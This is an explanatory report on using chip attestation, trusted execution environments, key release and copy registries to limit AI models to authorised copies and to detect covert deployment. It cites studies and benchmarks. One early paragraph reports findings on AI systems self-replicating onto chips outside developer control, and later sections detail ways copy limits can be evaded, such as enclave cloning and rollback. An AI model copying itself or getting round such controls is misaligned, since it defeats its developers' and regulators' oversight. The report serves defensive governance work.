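# Using chip attestation to limit AI models to authorised copies and to detect covert large-scale deployment

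## What attestation proves and what counts as one copy

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, and each time that file is loaded onto a new set of enough AI chips, another copy of the model can run. Chip attestation lets a processor prove to a remote party which device it is and what software it has loaded. The processor signs a short report with a key that never leaves it, and the remote party checks the signature. Network operators already use such reports to decide which machines to admit. Some AI governance researchers want to use them to count running copies, either to limit a model to an authorised number or to detect undeclared ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes past deployments among the facts that chips could one day report in a form outsiders can verify.

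### Copying the file, and who would do it

Anyone who can read a file of model weights can make an exact copy of it. Ordinary AI chips will run the copy, because they carry out whatever arithmetic the software gives them and don't check where the numbers came from. Rules that can't stop the file from being copied might still control the chips needed to run it. O'Gara and colleagues base their case for hardware controls on this difference between software and chips. Data and algorithms spread around the world at almost no cost, whereas a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold. Very few companies make the advanced ones, and high-end data-centre AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023.

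Covert large-scale deployment means running many copies of a model without telling the party entitled to know. It covers four cases, which differ a good deal in who that party is and how hard the operator will work to mislead it.

A licensee may run more copies than its licence permits. Suppose a developer licenses a company to run 100 copies in the company's own data centre, and the company runs 300. The company obtained the weights lawfully, owns its chips, and has a contract and a reputation to lose.

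Someone who steals the weights from a developer's servers and then rents or buys chips has none of those ties and will not voluntarily report to anyone.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that hardware mechanisms could help governments check each other's compliance with limits on military AI. A government that wanted to cheat could declare some data centres and hide others, and it could have a national laboratory try to tamper with the chips.

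Lastly, an AI system might copy its own weights onto chips outside its developer's control. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that success on self-replication tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though only in simplified settings and with no evidence of spontaneous attempts. Gupta (2026) reports in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns* that the AI developer Anthropic has since said small models may be months away from spreading across household devices such as smart ovens. A scheme that covers only data-centre chips would miss copies on household devices.

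### Where the proposal comes from

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) includes the idea of using chip attestation and a limit on copies to counter covert deployment. Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, published the paper in April 2026. It is mainly about open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights. Gomes argues that restricting access to these models without offering a supervised alternative pushes their use into places that nobody monitors, and that governments would do better to build safeguards into the chips.

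A table in the paper sets five threats against four layers of defence. The threats are the removal of safety training, the extraction of a model by outsiders, covert large-scale deployment, sanctions evasion and large-scale misuse. Against covert deployment Gomes enters the following:

| Layer | Measures |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Chip-level attestation; single-instance enforcement |
| Software | Metering of access through the provider's interface; runtime monitoring |
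| Institutions | Audit obligations; reporting requirements |
| Liability | Liability for platforms that host unattested deployments |

Single-instance enforcement, a mechanism that lets only one authorised copy run at a time, returns as the middle item of three starting rules for chips that can attest:

1. Every training run above a set amount of computation must leave a signed record of the quantities metered and the chips involved.
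2. Models whose training took roughly as much computation as today's frontier models must run only in attested instances, so that nobody can replicate them without authorisation.
3. Chips must report their compliance at regular intervals. A missed report brings reduced capability, with no immediate shutdown.

Gomes makes a policy argument and ran no experiment. The paper bases the technical side of the copy limit on TALOS and Keyfort, two prototypes for moving small protected programs between machines, and Gomes claims only that they supply part of the foundation. Gomes also grants that the protection these systems rely on suits smaller models for now, since most of it covers general-purpose processors but not the AI chips beside them. The second rule plainly restricts how models are deployed, because it ties a frontier model to authorised instances, although Gomes writes that the rules do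 not restrict deployment. How severe the restriction is depends on what counts as an instance and how many the authority allows, and the rule as worded specifies neither.

### How a chip proves what it is running

The standard vocabulary for attestation comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that publishes the internet's technical specifications. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) describes an architecture that does not depend on any one maker's chips. The party that checks reports is called the verifier. The exchange runs as follows, with differences between products left out.

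1. The maker equips each chip with a signing key. The chip can generate the key internally, so that the secret half never leaves it. Alternatively the factory generates the key and copies it in, and then the factory has to guard it too. The maker signs a certificate for the public half, which vouches that the matching secret sits inside a genuine device.
2. The machine measures its software as it starts. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short string that changes completely if a single bit of the input changes. Code in permanent memory hashes the program that loads the operating system, that program hashes the core of the operating system, and so on upwards, each layer hashing the next before starting it. Nothing measures the bottom layer, so trust in it rests on the maker's word.
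3. The verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the measurements and the nonce. The report can also carry data from the program itself.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate, the nonce against the one it sent, and the measurements against reference values, a list of hashes for software it accepts.
6. The verifier consults revocation lists, which name keys that have leaked and software versions with known flaws.

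The nonce, an unpredictable number chosen by the verifier, prevents replay. Without it, an operator could record a good report on Monday, load different software on Tuesday and send Monday's report again. A report that contains the nonce must date from after the verifier chose it. Revocation matters because the hardware does fail. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) mentions side channels, active attacks and tricks with memory addresses among the flaws researchers have found in such systems, and points out that a verifier can reject affected versions because the measurement identifies them.

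A report that passes all these checks proves that a genuine chip from a known maker had loaded particular software and signed the report after a particular moment. This leaves several gaps for anyone counting copies.

A chip can be genuine without being authorised. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that allows only its own laptops on its network, and so would refuse a healthy laptop of the same make that it doesn't own. To enforce a copy limit, the authority must likewise distinguish authorised chips from others of the same make, so it must keep a list of individual device keys as well as trust the manufacturer.

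The report also covers only the machine's state when it signed. That state can change immediately afterwards, and a verifier can only shorten the interval between reports by requesting them more often. Most measurements cover what was loaded but not what the program then did. TALOS, described in *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025), also measures the program while it runs, but it is a research prototype.

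The most important gap here is that attestation establishes what one device is running, but not whether other devices are running the same thing. If a thousand chips run identical software, each will produce a valid report that contains no information about the others. Identifying the copies requires a registry, a service that collects and counts the reports and records which instances are authorised and active.

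### Measuring the weights

To enforce a copy limit, the verifier needs to know which model a chip has loaded, as well as which program it is running. Schnabl and colleagues built a system that provides this information, so that users can check that they are talking to a model that has passed an audit. Their program receives the weights in encrypted form, decrypts them inside a protected part of the processor, hashes them and puts the hash into the signed report. They ran it on Amazon's cloud with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, compressed to 4 bits per parameter (a parameter is one of the numbers a model learns). It produced 1.84 tokens, or word fragments, per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip without the protection. Much of that difference comes from running on a general-purpose processor, and the researchers expect a version on suitable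 graphics chips to lose far less speed. The experiment shows that attestation can identify weights, but applying the result to a model a hundred times larger, spread over several AI chips, is an extrapolation.

Any change to a model's file, including compression or further training, changes its hash. When Schnabl and colleagues compressed the model, they had the protected program do the compression itself and publish a signed statement linking the old hash to the new one. A chip that runs only listed hashes would refuse an altered model, which suits a developer enforcing a licence. But an inspector searching for a known hash could miss the model, because the operator can change the hash by altering one number in a trillion.

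### Protected programs and sealed storage

Whoever controls a machine can normally read and change anything in its memory, so a measurement taken at start-up would be little evidence of what is running an hour later. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor, addresses this by isolating a program from the machine's operating system and operator. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes the usual mechanism, in which an encryption engine encrypts data on its way to memory and decrypts it only when the processor needs it. The data stay secret even when an attacker has taken over the operating system. A program inside a TEE is called an enclave. Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected a single process and had little memory. Later ones protect a whole virtual machine, a change that Schnabl and colleagues credit with making AI workloads feasible.

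Attestation lets a distant party tell a real enclave from a simulation on an ordinary computer, and the TEE's isolation stops the operator from swapping the program after the measurement. Together they let the owner of a machine-learning model send it out encrypted and release the key only to a device whose report passes. Birkholz and colleagues list this among the standard uses of attestation.

An enclave loses its memory when the power goes off, so it seals any data it needs to keep across a restart. The chip derives an encryption key from a secret in its own circuits and, in the strictest form of sealing, from the measurement of the enclave that requests it. The enclave encrypts the data with that key and stores the result on an ordinary disk. After the restart, the same program on the same chip gets the same key and recovers the data. A different chip or an altered program gets a different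 key, so a stolen disk of sealed weights is useless in another machine. Sealing does not prevent an operator from starting two enclaves on one chip from the same sealed file, or from giving an enclave last month's file in place of today's.

### What "one copy" means

Attestation identifies devices and programs, whereas a licence or treaty would be written in terms of copies, and people use the word "instance" for at least three different things.

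In an operating system, an instance is a process, which is a running program with its own memory. TALOS works at this level and, according to Gomes, blocks duplicates by tying each instance of an application to one system identifier. However, software for serving large models often starts a separate process for every chip, so counting processes would record many copies where an engineer would see one.

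For the people who run AI hardware, an instance is the group of chips that together hold one complete set of weights. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, has 1 terabyte of weights, or 1,000 gigabytes. If each chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, eight chips have 1,536 gigabytes, which leaves 536 for the conversations in progress. One copy therefore occupies eight chips, and an operator with 10,000 chips can run 1,250 copies.

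A user is more likely to mean by "one copy" a service with a memory, such as an assistant that recalls last week's conversation or an agent halfway through a task. The provider may send each message, along with the stored history, to whichever group of chips is free, so that one continuing assistant uses hundreds of groups in a week. Conversely, someone who duplicates the stored history can start a second agent from it on the same eight chips, so that there are two agents but the hardware shows one set of weights. This meaning may be the one that matters for concerns about an AI system copying itself, and it is the hardest to determine from a chip.

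The group of chips is the most practical unit for a scheme based on attestation, because chips sign the reports. But for an eight-chip AI server, a verifier has to combine eight reports into one finding. Birkholz and colleagues describe an approach for devices in which several parts sign reports. In their example, a large network router, each circuit board reports on itself, and a main board gathers the reports and passes them to the verifier. An eight-chip server could do the same, provided the verifier can also confirm that the eight chips belong to the same group and that no chip is reporting for two groups.

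### From a limit of one to a cap of N

Taken literally, single-instance enforcement would allow only eight of the 10,000 chips to run the model. Suppose a group of eight generates 10,000 tokens a second in total and each user receives 50. The group could then serve 200 people at once, and a service with a million simultaneous users would need 5,000 groups. With a single copy, one failed chip would also take down the whole service, every software update would interrupt it, and customers on other continents would get slower replies. A limit of one copy might suit a model that its developer keeps for internal research, but it would be unworkable for a commercial provider.

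The practical rule is a cap of N instances, after which the registry refuses to authorise more. A licensee with a cap of 100 would fill 800 chips. The rule also has to define what an instance may consist of. If the licensee compresses the model from 8 bits per parameter to 4, the weights shrink to 500 gigabytes and fit on four chips, so the same 10,000 chips could hold 2,500 copies. Because a cap on copies then no longer determines how many chips are used, a careful licence would cap both.

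Neither of them caps how much the model is used. The 200 users in the illustration share one set of weights, because the chips process many requests together. If better software doubles the output of each group, 100 authorised copies can serve 40,000 people at once instead of 20,000, and the registry's count stays at 100. The licensee could also switch the same copies from customer service to cyberattacks without changing the count. A developer who cares about the volume of use needs to meter requests or tokens, which is roughly what Gomes puts in the software row of the table. A cap on copies can limit how much hardware runs the model at any one time.

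### Preventing copies and detecting them

A scheme can try to stop an extra copy from starting or to detect one that is already running. Proposals often mention both together, although the two goals have different requirements.

Preventing unauthorised copies from running requires control of the weights or the chips. If the developer has only ever released the weights in encrypted form, and gives the key only to enclaves that the registry has approved, a copy beyond the authorised number cannot be decrypted and so cannot start. This works mainly against licensees, who depend on the developer for the key. Withholding the key does not stop anyone who already has a readable copy, such as a successful thief, a state that trained the model itself, or anyone using an open-weight model. Stopping them would require chips that block the model from running.

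An inspector can detect covert deployment without controlling the weights, but must be able to observe the chips. Cryptography alone cannot stop an operator from declining to send an attestation report. Suppose a licensee has 10,000 chips and declares 100 copies running on 800 of them. It can supply valid reports for all 800, but those reports contain no information about the other 9,200 chips, which could hold another 1,150 copies at the same eight chips per copy. To check those chips, the inspector would first have to know that they exist and who has them, and would then need either a report from each one or other evidence of what it is doing.

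## Locking the weights to approved chips

A developer that has never let outsiders read its weights can control which machines run them by shipping the weights encrypted. A key service then releases the decryption key only to a machine that has passed attestation. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs, a company that assesses the security of AI systems, and Anthropic, gives a reference design for this. It also lists attacks to expect, but reports no experiments.

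### Releasing the key

The sequence below follows that design and adds a separate check on every AI chip.

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key. It then encrypts the data key with a second key, which stays inside a key management service, a server that decrypts for approved callers but never gives out its own key. The encrypted weights can now sit in ordinary cloud storage, and a thief who copies them from there has nothing that will run.
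2. The licensee starts the loading program in an enclave on the host processor, and the processor signs a report on it. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with its list of approved programs. This rules out a simulated enclave, as well as a modified loader that would write the decrypted weights to disk. The service must also refuse an enclave in debug mode, because the operator can inspect its memory.
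3. Each AI chip signs a report of its own. Without this check, a sound enclave could pass the weights to a chip with its protection switched off, or to one whose firmware has a known flaw. If the developer keeps a list of device keys, the check also excludes genuine chips that belong to someone else.
4. The enclave creates a temporary key pair and puts the public half in its report. The service encrypts the data key with that public half and sends it back. All traffic between the enclave and the service passes through software that the licensee controls, but that software can't open the reply.
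5. The service logs the release. A log entry prevents nothing by itself, but it lets the developer notice a release that nobody requested. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service disconnected except when an enclave has to load the weights.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how the processor and chip reports work together on a current server. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which protect a whole virtual machine, supply a signed report on that machine. The GPU (graphics processing unit, the most common kind of AI chip) supplies another, and releases the session keys for its protected mode only after the chain of reports has been verified. The procedure so far does not limit how many enclaves can obtain the key to the weights, so a copy limit also needs a registry.

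A matching measurement helps only if someone has verified that the approved loader does not leak the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to read the source code and confirm that the running program came from it. One way to confirm this is a reproducible build, in which the developer and the licensee each compile the program and get the same file, byte for byte. If only one party builds it, the others must trust that it added nothing. Before anyone measures the loader, an intruder who controls the build machine can also insert code that leaks the weights, and the tampered loader will then match the approved list.

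Where the key service runs determines who can bypass it. A service run by the cloud company is convenient because it can often check enclave reports already. But an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account can edit the access policy and decrypt the weights without an enclave, and the cloud company could do the same. Running the service on the developer's own machine avoids this, although the developer must then write its own code for protecting keys and checking reports, and a mistake in either could expose the weights.

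The service can also run inside the enclave, so that the key never exists outside protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels for model weights as effectively requiring this. It protects well against theft but works poorly for limiting copies, because a licensee's enclave that already holds the key can start without anyone's approval.

### Tying the report to the weights

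The enclave program in this design is a generic loader that contains no weights, so its measurement is the same whichever model it loads. The key release gives some evidence of which model is running, because the data key opens only one model's file. But a later report from the same enclave proves only that an approved loader is running, and the operator could have loaded a different model since the key release. A registry that tracks which model is on which chips therefore needs reports that cover the weights too.

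Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, makes the same point about records of what AI agents did. Start-up measurements identify a machine's configuration, but they identify the model only if someone has also measured the model file. Sokolov tried this on a software imitation of a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that accumulates hashes of what a computer loads, using a digest in one register to stand in for the model. The checking program accepted the expected digest with a fresh nonce, flagged a swapped digest, and rejected an old report replayed against a new nonce. The test confirms that the logic works, but it used no security hardware and hashed no actual model. Sokolov adds that not all operators measure their models today.

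A loader can hash the weights after decrypting them and put the hash in the signed report, as Schnabl and colleagues did with an 8-billion-parameter model. Alternatively, the developer can write the expected hash into the loader's code, so that the loader rejects any other weights. The program's measurement then identifies the model it runs, and a verifier needs no new report format. But the developer has to approve a new program for every version of the model, whereas a generic loader rarely changes. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, so including it doesn't break Pattern Labs and Anthropic's rule against storing the model owner's secrets in the enclave program.

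*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a common format for reports that carry the hash. It is an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, not a standard, and it expires on 2 September 2026. For each request, the enclave signs a receipt containing its measurements and hashes of the weights, the request and the answer. Large models come in many files, so the weights hash may cover a manifest that lists a hash for each file. The cryptography takes about 37 microseconds per request, and Tsyrulnikov's company has produced receipts on a machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU in Google's cloud.

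The receipt contains only a hash of the attestation report, so the verifier has to obtain and check the report separately. The draft also leaves it to implementers to prove that the signing key was created inside the enclave. If they skip that step, an operator could sign well-formed receipts on an unprotected computer.

### Protection inside the AI chip or around it

AI chips are separate from the host processor, so the enclave has to extend to them somehow. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare two designs.

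With native support, the AI chip has its own trusted execution environment. It receives encrypted weights, decrypts them into private memory, turns off debugging features and performance counters, and signs reports about itself. In the strictest version, the data key goes straight to the chip, and the host processor only forwards data it can't read. NVIDIA's current GPUs instead work with a protected virtual machine on the host, which handles the weights unencrypted and re-encrypts them before sending them to the GPU, so both ends need protection and attestation. Before the GPU accepts anything, it goes through secure boot, generates keys, sets up a firewall and attests itself. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) examines this sequence.

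The bridged design is for chips without such features. Either the host's hardware gives the enclave sole access to the chip, or the operator treats the whole virtual machine, including the chip, as the enclave. The weights cross to the chip unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this approach "is not airtight" and would call it secure only with isolation and disabled debugging on the chip itself.

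A bigger weakness for a copy limit is that the bridged design doesn't require the chip to sign anything. The processor's report can show that an approved loader is running, but the verifier may have to trust the host about which chips are attached and how many. With native support, each chip provides its own signature, which a registry can count.

Published descriptions disagree about whether NVIDIA's native protection encrypts the weights in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid write that it does. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) says that the memory is not encrypted and that a firewall controls access to it, and *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) says the same of the H100. In Yin and Wang's tests, a chain of 96,000 matrix multiplications on weights already in the GPU took only 0.12% longer with protection on, which fits their account. The question matters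 mainly if an attacker has physical access to the chip.

### One report for a group of chips

When a large model is split across chips, they constantly exchange intermediate results. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper treats the AI chip as a single device and does not cover the security of the connections between chips. A scheme for frontier models needs an attestation report for the whole group, showing which chips belong to it, that each is in protected mode, and that their links lead only to one another.

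Chrapek and colleagues note that NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection between GPUs, is unprotected between H100s. The solution for the H100 and the rest of the Hopper generation was to give one customer all the GPUs attached to a server and assume that nobody else could reach the links. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts NVLink traffic and lets several customers share one server.

Yin and Wang tested that arrangement on a server with eight B300 GPUs, a Blackwell model. Host software called Fabric Manager divides the GPUs into fixed groups of one, two, four or eight. They ran two protected virtual machines side by side with two GPUs each. Each machine saw only its own pair, and the GPUs in a pair exchanged data at 510 gigabytes per second. They also started two machines with four GPUs each at the same time, and both passed GPU attestation. Software faults prevented them from running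 workloads on the four-GPU machines, and a Fabric Manager bug blocked the eight-GPU test.

Asad and Grunseid did run models across eight B200 GPUs, which are also Blackwell chips, in protected mode. Each B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the eight have 1,464 gigabytes in total. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example needs 1,000 gigabytes for its weights, so one copy would fit.

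A customer's virtual machine on such a server can obtain a TDX report on itself, a report from each GPU and its own view of the links. It can't obtain signed evidence about the Fabric Manager program that formed the group, or about the routing tables in the switches, which determine where traffic may go. The host controls both, and in a licensing scheme the host may be the licensee. Encryption on the links should limit what misdirected traffic reveals, but Asad and Grunseid assumed protected mode is secure, and Yin and Wang did not try to break it. Yin and Wang suggest moving Fabric Manager into a virtual machine that can itself attest, and signing the routing state.

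For now, a verifier would have to assemble the group report from its parts. The software in the virtual machine could send all eight GPUs the same nonce, check their reports and put a hash of them into the processor's report, much as the main board does in the router example from Birkholz and colleagues. That would tie eight device keys to one virtual machine, and the registry could reject any key that appeared in two groups. The verifier would still depend on the host for information about how the GPUs are wired together.

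NVIDIA now offers protection for a whole rack. Its Vera Rubin NVL72 system joins 72 GPUs and 36 processors, and NVIDIA lists it as in full production. NVIDIA's description of the platform calls it the first rack-scale trusted execution environment, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* promises nearly the same performance at that scale as without encryption. VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every bus, including all the NVLink connections. These are largely a manufacturer's claims about a new product, and encrypting every connection doesn't by itself produce one report on all the parts. In the abstract of a talk for the CC Summit (2026) in June, NVIDIA still called it a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as a unified system, though it also promised to discuss its solution for protection across several machines.

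There is less evidence about links between servers on an ordinary data-centre network. Some operators process the prompt on one set of machines and generate the answer on another, which sends intermediate data over that network. Asad and Grunseid consider this arrangement structurally harder under protection, but neither they nor Yin and Wang measured it.

### What protection costs

Protected mode reduces a GPU's output by anywhere from almost nothing to more than half, depending on the model, the workload and especially the software. The largest loss was about 59%, measured by Yin and Wang on a B300 serving one request at a time, where GLM-4.7-Flash ran 2.42 times slower in protected mode. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured two models on a rented cloud machine. The table compares their results with those of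 the other studies. Models labelled "mixture" use only some of their parameters for each token.

| Model | Chips | Workload | Output lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | H100 | Various batch and input sizes | 4–8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B | One H100 | 10 requests per second | 15.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (mixture) | One H100 | 5 requests per second | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
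| Qwen3-8B | One B200 | 16–64 requests at once, standard software | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters (mixture) | Four B200s | 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out, tuned software | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| The same | Eight B200s | The same | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen3.5-397B (mixture) | Eight B200s | 256 tokens out; input rising from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens | 11.1%, falling to 1.9% | Asad and Grunseid |
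| In-house models of 41 and 43 billion parameters | Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| GPT-OSS-120B | B300 | Online service, 1.19 requests per second | 1.1% | Yin and Wang |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B (mixture) | B300 | Continuous text generation | 27.6% | Yin and Wang |

Wang and colleagues themselves give losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide by the protected speed. The table divides by the normal speed.

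Protection hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic, but it does slow the sending of data and commands to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that it adds about 12 microseconds to every command from the host, and in one test, standard software sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation. Bundling the commands removes most of that delay. Encrypting NVLink also reduces the bandwidth between GPUs by 10–18%. No software setting avoids this loss, although an operator can divide the model so that the GPUs exchange less data.

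Yin and Wang traced much of the slowdown in protected mode to copying operations that normally overlap but have to run one at a time in that mode. Turning off one scheduling option raised the protected output of Qwen3.6-27B from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. They put the remaining slowdown at about 1%, but their comparison was with an unprotected run that also had the option off. The unprotected server produced 4,522 tokens per second at its default setting, so the protected server was still 9% slower.

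The lowest figures come from two companies that sell confidential computing, Confidential.ai (Asad and Grunseid) and Phala (Yin and Wang). Most of Yin and Wang's figures are from single runs. Wang and colleagues, who work at Mozilla's Anonym, advise reserving 15–25% extra capacity on a similar machine. They ran their tests with Secure Boot, which checks the start-up software, turned off, so a strict key service might have refused their configuration.

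Under a cap on copies, a licensee can't recover lost output simply by buying more chips. If each of its 100 authorised copies loses 15% of its output, they do the work of 85, and the licensee would need permission for about 118 copies to restore its original output.

A copy also starts more slowly in protected mode, because the weights have to pass through the encrypted connection to the GPU. Yin and Wang took 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B into a protected B300 with the standard loader, and 8.4 seconds with a loader they had redesigned for protected mode. Asad and Grunseid did not time attestation or virtual machine start-up, so their low percentages leave out the time needed to release the key.

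A server can also run a model on its general-purpose processors alone, which avoids the need to secure AI chips and their links. *Evaluating the Performance of the DeepSeek Model in Confidential Computing Environment* (2025) tests DeepSeek models under TDX, which has enough memory for them. The paper assumes that a shared cloud could leak both the user's data and the model.

Chrapek and colleagues report that TDX adds an overhead of 5.5–10.7% when running Llama 2 on one processor and 12–24% on two, where traffic between the processors needs encryption. These percentages compare one processor run with another. Schnabl and colleagues found a roughly hundredfold performance gap between a protected processor and an unprotected GPU, which better indicates what a provider would lose by doing without AI chips.

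### When readable weights get out

All of these checks happen before the enclave receives the key, so they have no effect on a readable copy of the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list many ways such a copy could appear. Developers normally train models outside any enclave, so a readable file exists before encryption and may survive on a training server or in a backup. They suggest destroying the file after encryption, or training inside a trusted execution environment from the start. An insider might edit the key service's policy so that it decrypts for a program outside the enclave. A device key leaked from a chip could let an ordinary computer pose as an approved one.

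Old software is also a risk. If the developer retires a loader because of a security flaw but forgets to remove its measurement from the approved list, an attacker can start the old loader, pass every check and use the flaw to read out the weights. A stolen file that is still encrypted may also be worth keeping for an attacker, in case the key leaks later.

The developer can fix each of these faults by correcting the policy, removing the old loader or issuing new keys, but these fixes do not affect a readable copy already on someone else's disk. Whoever has that copy can run it without contacting the key service, so the log does not record its use. Unless the chips themselves block unlicensed models, the holder can run as many copies as its hardware allows.

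## Allowing only the authorised number of copies

While the weights stay encrypted, a developer can try to limit how many copies run as well as where they run. Key release alone doesn't limit the number of copies, because an approved machine may be able to start the approved program twice. Most research on the problem uses SGX, Intel's TEE for single processes. Intel has dropped SGX from recent desktop processors but still offers it on servers. The prototypes described below protect small programs, and none ran a large AI model.

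### Two enclaves with one identity

SGX reports distinguish different programs on one machine, and one program on different machines. But two enclaves running the same program on the same machine have the same identity. Wilde, Gruel and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Forking Way* that the hardware offers no way to tell them apart. A verifier that receives two valid reports can't know whether they came from one enclave or two. Wilde and colleagues studied only SGX systems, but expect other TEEs to have similar limitations.

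The two enclaves can also open each other's sealed data, because the chip derives the same sealing key for both. If the loader seals the decryption key for the weights so that it can restart without contacting the key service, a second enclave on the same machine could open the sealed file too. Two copies could then be running when the key service had logged only one release.

Briongos and Soriente (2023), in *No Forking Way*, separate this case from two kinds of copying that SGX does prevent:

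| What someone tries to copy | Does SGX prevent it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The memory of a running enclave | Yes | The processor ties each encrypted page of memory to one enclave |
| The program and its sealed data, onto another machine | Yes | The other machine derives a different key and can't open the data |
| The program and its sealed data, as a second enclave on the same machine | No | Both enclaves derive the same key |

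Only the machine's resources limit how many enclaves it can run, and large models can reach that limit. The eight-chip server in the earlier example has no room for a second copy of the trillion-parameter model unless the licensee compresses the weights, but a single chip could hold more than 20 copies of an 8-gigabyte model.

Duplicating the registry would do more damage than making one extra copy of the model. If the registry runs in an enclave and someone starts it twice, each instance counts only the copies it has authorised, so a cap of 100 copies would allow 200.

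### Why counters don't limit copies

Many enclave programs already have a defence against rollback, the restarting of an enclave from an old but validly sealed state. Suppose a licence allows a million requests and the enclave seals a running total. An operator who restores last month's file resets the total to last month's value. The usual defence is a monotonic counter, a number kept in hardware that can only increase. As Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues (2017) describe in *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory*, the enclave raises the counter each time it saves its state and writes the new value into the saved file. After a restart, it compares the value in the file with the counter, and if the file is old, its value is too low.

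The counter doesn't stop cloning. It shows that the data are current, but not whether another enclave is using the same data, so two enclaves that start from the newest file both pass the check. Briongos and Soriente examined 72 SGX applications and found 14 vulnerable to cloning, including three that already used counters against rollback.

A program can use a counter to enforce a single instance if it raises the counter when it starts, as well as or instead of when it saves. Gregor, Ozga and colleagues (2020), in *Trust Management as a Service*, do this in PALÆMON, a service that attests programs and hands them their keys. PALÆMON keeps a version number in its database and compares it with a hardware counter:

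1. At start-up the two numbers must match, or the program exits.
2. The program raises the counter by one before it accepts any request, and checks that the counter is now exactly one ahead. A higher value means that another instance has started as well, so the program exits.
3. The database number stays one behind while the program runs, so any other instance that tries to start finds a mismatch.
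4. During an orderly shutdown the program raises the database number, and the two match again.

After a power cut the numbers don't match, so PALÆMON won't restart. Gregor and colleagues accept this and treat every crash as an attack. They assume well-maintained machines with backup power, and another PALÆMON instance to take over after an unplanned failure. An operator with thousands of AI chips would find this harder to accept, because one of its machines is likely to fail every few days and someone would have to intervene each time.

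Hardware counters are also slow. Gregor and colleagues report that SGX counters allow at most 20 increments a second and wear out with frequent use, which is one reason PALÆMON increments its counter only once per start. *CRISP* (2024) reports similar problems with the counters in Trusted Platform Modules and instead uses a counter in a protected area of flash storage, which lasts longer and responds faster.

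A counter of either kind normally belongs to one server. Brandenburger and colleagues note that a program can't stop on one server and continue on another with the same counter. Even PALÆMON's method therefore allows one instance on each machine, so a licensee with 1,250 servers could start 1,250 copies. Capping the total across a data centre requires a record that covers all the machines.

### What each remedy must trust

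Three kinds of remedy appear in the literature, and they differ mainly in whom or what the developer has to trust.

| Remedy | What the developer must trust | What it can count |
|---|---|---|
| Central registry | The registry's operator, or the TEE it runs in | Every copy that needs a key or a lease from it |
| Replicated registry | The TEE hardware and more than half of the storage servers | The same |
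| Local detection | The processor, and correct information about its model | Enclaves running the same program on one machine |

A registry of either type first has to distinguish between enclaves with identical measurements. It can use the temporary key pair from key release, because every enclave creates a new pair when it starts. Wilde and colleagues call such keys ephemeral identities and consider them effective for enclaves that keep no stored state, but note that changing identities make it harder to add and remove members of a system. With this method, a second enclave that requests the key to the weights appears in the registry as a new entry and counts towards the cap. One that doesn't request the key can't decrypt the weights, provided the loader never seals the key for later use.

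The group report described earlier would give the registry another check, because a second enclave on the same server would have to list AI chips already registered to the first. None of the SGX prototypes tested this.

A central registry is the simplest arrangement. If the developer runs it, the developer needs to trust only its own staff and security, but the licensee depends on the developer to keep its service running. PALÆMON offers a compromise, because it runs in an enclave that both sides can attest. A change to the rules, such as a higher cap, needs approval from a board on which each side can hold a veto. Gregor and colleagues designed PALÆMON partly for a company that sells machine-learning software and wanted to limit how many models a customer could produce with that software. This limits training runs rather than copies, but the commercial motive is the same.

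If a central registry fails, no new copy can start, and running copies stop when their permission expires. In *ReplicaTEE*, Soriente, Karame and colleagues (2018) therefore built a registry that runs on several machines. They were concerned about services that limit password guesses. If a service allows three tries per account, an attacker who can start 100 separate enclaves of it gets 300.

In ReplicaTEE, the owner of an application sets a maximum number of enclaves, hands the secret key to a group of management enclaves and can then go offline. The management enclaves attest each new enclave, check the count against the maximum, and send the new enclave the key and an expiry time for its permission. One management enclave leads, and another takes over if it fails. They record every step in a separate storage service, which puts all requests in a single order. If two act at once, they serve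 the same request twice, which is harmless, rather than admitting two different copies.

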